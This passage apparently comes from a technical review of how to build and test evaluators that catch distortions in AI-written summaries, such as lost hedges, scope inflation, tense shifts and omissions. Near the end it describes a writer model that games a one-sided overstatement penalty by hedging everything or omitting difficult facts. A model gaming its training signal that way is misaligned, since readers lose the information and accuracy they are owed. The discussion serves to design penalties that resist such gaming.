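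If the extraction step removes a hedge, the later steps can't compare it. Some current prompts try to prevent this. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong. The one in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) has the model keep attributions that are part of the meaning, and keep a vague claim "equally vague or omit it". Omitting a claim is risky, because it then never reaches the checker.

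A prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does the opposite. For wording such as "may be", it has the model extract the plain factual association, as long as documentation or common opinion supports it. It also requires claims to be extracted exactly as stated, so the model could extract "D may lower the risk of stroke" with or without the "may".

Copying is safer, but a copied sentence can still lack information that the next step needs. The source sentence about stroke doesn't say who was in the trial, for example. A record with separate fields solves this:

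| Field | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | D lowers the risk of stroke | D lowers the risk of stroke |
| Hedges | "suggest", "may" | None |
| Who holds the view | The trial's authors | Not stated |
| Population | Not stated here; the trial enrolled adults aged 65 to 80 with mild hypertension | Not stated here; the previous sentence names the same group |
| Tense | Present, for a possibility | Present, for a fact |

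The extractor should also have no fixed limit on the number of claims. *Decomposed Entailment* allows at most ten per answer, so every later check would miss a distortion in the eleventh claim of a long summary.

### Matching, checking and comparing

Matching has to return every source passage that bears on a claim. If it returns only the most similar one, a retraction two pages later never reaches the judge. Matching errors also affect later steps, since a claim that the matcher wrongly leaves unpaired looks like both a fabrication and an omission. Belem and colleagues used such a matching step for whole documents. They tested the X-ray report version on 160 rewrites that deliberately raised, lowered or kept the certainty, and its verdicts generally went in the right direction.

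The support check then only has to test whether the source makes the same claim at some strength, because the next step compares the strengths. "D lowers the risk of stroke" passes the support check because the source also links D to stroke, but it fails the strength comparison. The evaluator therefore reports the error as a lost hedge, which tells a developer what to fix.

The comparison can use a blind pairwise judge like the one Belem and colleagues built, with one question about certainty and another about scope and tense. Asking each question with the two texts in both orders makes four calls per claim. The judge's answer has to include a direction, because a summary can also understate its source. The wording can follow the rubric of Zahraei and colleagues, whose judge checks whether the output changed, weakened, corrected or avoided the claim, and accepts the loss of peripheral details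 such as the number of researchers.

Some pairs have no single correct label. Whether "D lowers blood pressure in older adults" claims more than the trial showed depends on how the reader interprets the generic statement. Ding and colleagues have annotators label a sentence ambiguous when different readings of it lead to different labels, and an evaluator could do the same.

### Omissions and arrangement

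The fifth step must specify the reader, since a patient and a statistician need different facts from the same trial. It must also search the whole output before flagging an omission, because the matcher may have missed a rewording such as "some people had to give up D". For long sources, a model trained on past summaries can rank the source claims first, which keeps *u* small.

The last step is the least developed. A judge reads the whole output, lists what a reader would infer about causes, sequence and comparisons, and checks each inference against the source. In the drug D summary, the stroke claim directly follows a trial result, so a reader will probably assume the trial counted strokes. DoveScore could check the order of events more systematically, but it could not check inferences like this one. Language models also tend to accept false conclusions that true fragments suggest, so human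 reviewers should check this step more often than the other steps.

### Testing the evaluator with planted changes

Testing such a system requires changing faithful outputs in known ways and checking which step flags the changes. Each harmful change needs a harmless one of about the same size for comparison. Otherwise, an evaluator that flags any difference will seem good at detecting harmful changes.

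| Distortion | Harmful change | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Delete the withdrawals | Delete the equal group sizes |
| Lost hedge | "may lower" becomes "lowers" | "may lower" becomes "might lower" |
| Lost attribution | Delete "the authors suggest that" | "the authors" becomes "the researchers" |
| Association to cause | "Eleven patients on D stopped" becomes "D made eleven patients stop" | "stopped" becomes "quit" |
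| Scope inflation | "adults aged 65 to 80" becomes "adults" | "adults aged 65 to 80" becomes "65- to 80-year-olds" |
| Tense shift | "D lowered pressure" becomes "D lowers pressure" | "lowered" becomes "reduced" |
| Misleading arrangement | Delete only the dizziness count for D | Swap the order of the two counts |
| Understatement | "pressure fell" becomes "pressure may have fallen" | "fell" becomes "dropped" |

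Language models can write these edits, but their output needs checking. Chen and colleagues required every edit to stay within 10% of the original length, keep all the facts and avoid phrases such as "this study". Their pipeline discarded 24.2% of the candidates before any person saw them. Three rewrites of the prompt failed to stop the model from padding supposedly harmless sentences with phrases like "as is well known", and annotators thought 67.4% of the padded pairs changed the claim. A short program that rejected sentences containing listed phrases cut that share to 10.9%.

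Fixed rules may be enough to create omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* used rules to remove or blur 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications, 20 quantities, and 12 facts about time, cause or comparison. The mix is useful because a detector that catches a missing number may not catch a missing qualification.

People should then decide which version of each pair claims more, without knowing which is the original. Chen and colleagues also had annotators quote the words that went too far, which makes disagreements much easier to investigate. They warned annotators that deleting words can strengthen a claim, since someone who looks only for added content will miss the change from "may reduce noise" to "reduces noise". They also warned against treating every general statement as an overstatement, because definitions and physical constants really are general.

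Labels for whole summaries are a poor substitute for this work because, according to the title of *Averaging Bias*, "Human Faithfulness Annotations are not Locally Faithful".

Annotators can agree on almost every pair and still have a low kappa. For the harmless changes of formality, any two of Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed on 97.6% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.324. Nearly every correct answer was "no difference", so most of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa corrects for chance agreement. Keeping only edits with a high kappa would have removed some of the best controls.

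### Tests that a word counter can pass

Deleting "may" shortens a sentence. If every harmful edit in an evaluation shortens the text and every harmless one lengthens it, a program that only counts words will get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues checked four public collections of paired answers that researchers use to test judges and reward models for this problem. Simple predictors using only surface features, such as length and letter patterns, picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. One collection, RewardBench, was supposed to rule out a preference for long answers, but always picking the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. On a collection of overstated claims that some of the same researchers had built earlier, the simple predictors were right 99.6% of the time.

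Anyone who builds a test should therefore run a trivial method on it first. *COVERAGE-TRACE* tried one that counted how many words of the missing fact appeared in the summary. It reached an AUROC of 0.609, not far below the 0.640 of the best method that compared only the texts.

### An error count for 1,000 sentences

Suppose that of 1,000 sentences from AI summaries, 150 are distorted and 850 are sound. The mix is invented, but each rate is the average share of edits that changed the verdicts of Chen and colleagues' seven judges.

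| Sentences | Number | Rate | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed hedge | 60 | 0.210 | 12.6 | 47.4 |
| Strengthened quantifier | 40 | 0.445 | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Tense shift | 30 | 0.358 | 10.7 | 19.3 |
| Removed condition | 20 | 0.379 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| All distortions | 150 | | 48.7 | 101.3 |
| Sound | 850 | 0.055 | 46.8 | 803.2 |

The evaluator catches about 49 of the 150 distortions and raises about 47 false alarms, so about half of its flags are correct. Its verdicts are right for 85.2% of the sentences, only slightly more than the 85.0% that an evaluator would get by never flagging anything.

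A single detection rate would also be misleading. Here it is 32%, but the same judges would detect 21% if every distortion were a removed hedge and 45% if every distortion were a strengthened quantifier. The evaluation should therefore report results for each type of distortion separately.

The calculation treats the rate at which verdicts change as a detection rate, but the two differ. A judge that rejects both the original sentence and the overstated one hasn't changed its verdict, so this counts as a miss in the published rate. A verdict can also change in the wrong direction. For the sound sentences, the published figure is how often a harmless edit changed the verdict, so it leaves out cases where the judge wrongly rejected both versions. The real number of false alarms could therefore be much higher than 47. The rate also varied by type of harmless edit, from 0.029 for formatting changes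 to 0.084 for reordered clauses, which would mean 25 to 71 false alarms.

The flags are less useful when distortions are rare. With 15 distortions in the same proportions and 985 sound sentences, the evaluator would catch about 5 and raise about 54 false alarms, so only 8% of its flags would be right. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of peer reviews with planted hallucinations, found a similar problem when it ran its trained detector on real, human-written reviews from NeurIPS 2024. Two experts checked 200 of the flagged cases and confirmed 11. Planted errors are good for comparing detectors, but before relying on one, a team also needs to check a sample of its flags from ordinary outputs.

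### Prompts that name the distortions

A cheaper alternative to six steps is a single prompt that lists the errors to look for. *From Tokens to Semantics* includes one for summaries of financial texts, with ten categories:

- facts attributed to the wrong entity
- wrong numbers, percentages or dates
- lost or reversed negations
- events in the wrong order or at the wrong time
- invented causes
- conclusions that go beyond the text
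- invented details
- separate statements merged into a false one
- omitted qualifiers, which make tentative claims definite
- overgeneralization of narrow claims

GPT-4.1 receives the source, a list of the source's key facts and the summary. It returns each faulty claim with a category, an explanation and an overall severity. The last two categories cover lost hedges and widened scope, which most hallucination prompts don't mention. The prompt has no category for missing statements, but the list of key facts would make one easy to add. It also doesn't mention tense, and a lost attribution would have to go under a category meant for something else.

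The researchers ran the prompt twice on each summary and counted an error if either run found one. This catches more errors but also wrongly flags more sound sentences. If each run independently caught 21% of removed hedges and wrongly flagged 5.5% of sound sentences, two runs together would catch 38% and wrongly flag 11%. In practice, runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both increases would be smaller.

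The study doesn't show how accurate the prompt is for each category, because it used the judge's verdicts as the correct answers when testing other detectors. Its instructions for writing source texts may be as useful to other researchers as the prompt. To get models to omit qualifiers, the instructions call for a text with at least four or five important, heavily hedged claims. For overgeneralization, they call for narrow claims, such as ones about retail clients in one region during one quarter. Summaries of these texts contain mistakes the model actually made, rather than imitations added by editing.

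*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* provides the best evidence on whether it helps to name the errors a judge should look for. For each of two tasks, the researchers had a model generate 30 questions in five groups. The summary questions cover certainty, exaggerated scope, attribution, unsupported causes and missing conditions. A judge scored each text from 1 to 10 on every question. The researchers trained a small neural network on English examples to turn these scores into a verdict, and tested the method on other languages. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faithful texts judged correctly and the percentage of unfaithful texts judged correctly.

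| Judge and method | Answers based on retrieved evidence | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, plain prompt | 76.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, plain prompt plus the human annotators' guidelines | 78.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, 30 questions, no training | 77.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, 30 questions, trained network | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| OSS-120B, plain prompt | 80.9 | 74.5 |
| OSS-120B, 30 questions, trained network | 81.2 | 74.8 |

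The questions improved Qwen3-235B's results by almost five points on both tasks. OSS-120B, which had done better with a plain prompt, gained only 0.3. Stronger judges may already look for most of what the questions mention. Each test text was also labeled only faithful or unfaithful, so the gains could come from better detection of fabrications. At least six of the 30 questions for summaries ask, in slightly different words, whether the summary states speculation as fact, and nobody has checked whether they catch more lost hedges than one such question would.

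Results also depend on how a prompt uses the categories. In the same study, scoring each group of questions in a separate call beat scoring all of them at once by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but took five times as many calls. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) studied prompts for solving problems rather than judging texts, but found that detailed guidance on each kind of error worked better than a line or two. An instruction like "check for overgeneralization" is probably too brief on its own.

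### Benchmarks and trained detectors with separate labels

No 2026 benchmark seems to label all the distortions separately, though several label some of them. *GRACE* (2026) classifies errors in the individual steps of a model's reasoning about a text. In one of its two parts, "overreaching claim" is tied for the most common category, with 34.4% of errors. *GRACE* argues that a detector with a single yes-or-no output would not capture the variety of errors. But a claim can overreach by dropping a hedge, widening the scope or adding a conclusion the text doesn't draw, so this category is too broad to show which check failed.

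*HIVE* (2026) trains a detector to output an error type along with its verdict. The types include "fabrication", "unsupported" and "incomplete", but none covers overstatement. People who checked the labels agreed less on the type of error than on whether the answer was correct. Finer labels will always cause some disagreement of this kind, but *CalBrief* suggests a way to reduce its effect. It asked models to choose between four levels of evidence strength, then merged the answers into two. In some cases, this worked at least as well as asking for two levels directly. An evaluator can likewise collect detailed labels and merge those that people can't tell apart.

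*RIGOURATE* is the trained detector best suited to finding overstatement, because it compares each claim with evidence from elsewhere in the same paper. It was trained on more than 10,000 claims from machine learning papers. Eight language models scored the claims, and the researchers adjusted the scores using peer reviewers' comments. The detector gives each claim only a single score. But according to Chen and colleagues, an appendix to the paper reports that higher scores went with stronger wording about both probability and extent, so the same data might support separate scores for certainty and scope.

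Any fixed list of labels will also miss some distortions. Hagar and colleagues discovered attribution drift only because they read the errors that didn't fit their categories, so an evaluation should include an "other" category that someone reads regularly.

### What strict checking costs

False alarms add up quickly in a long summary. If an evaluator wrongly flags 5.5% of sound sentences and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in a perfectly sound summary of 20 sentences is

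1 − 0.945²⁰ = 0.68.

A rule that rejects any summary with a flag would therefore reject two thirds of the good ones. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias*, which says to label a sentence unfaithful "when in doubt", would probably make this worse, because good compression depends on merging sentences and leaving things out, and both can raise doubts. Showing an editor the flagged claims next to their sources, starting with the most serious, is more useful than rejecting the summary.

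The judge may also share the writer's biases. A model that tends to paraphrase a finding as "D lowers the risk of stroke" is unlikely to flag that sentence when judging another copy's output. Using a judge from a different model family helps, and a different kind of detector can check the judge's results. Belem and colleagues used a GPT model to judge other GPT models, and an older classifier ranked those models in the same order. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may all miss the same overstatement.

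Generating several summaries and looking for disagreements doesn't solve this. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, ten attempts at the same financial summary had the same meaning, as measured by embeddings, in 99% of the cases labeled as hallucinated. That measure probably misses a dropped "may", but it is also plausible that a model that drops a hedge once will usually drop it again.

The greatest risk comes from using the evaluator to train the writer. A model penalized only for overstatement can avoid every penalty by writing "D might possibly affect blood pressure in some people". Even without such training, the models in *CalBrief* were too cautious. A score based only on whether claims are supported also rewards a model for saying little, so *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) measures recall as well. Its benchmark uses 7,253 decisions about Formula 1 race strategy, where the data contains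 a complete list of the relevant facts. Both precision and recall improved when feedback from its checker guided the model's writing.

A training penalty for summaries therefore needs a term for each way of going wrong:

penalty = *a* × fabricated + *b* × inflated + *c* × weakened + *d* × omitted,

where each word stands for the number of such claims and the letters are weights. If *c* is zero, the easiest way to lower the penalty is to hedge everything, and if *d* is zero, it is to leave out anything difficult. The weights can't be the same for every use. A patient deciding whether to take D needs a high *d* for the dizziness, but a very high *c* could teach the model to remove doubts that the trial's authors actually expressed.
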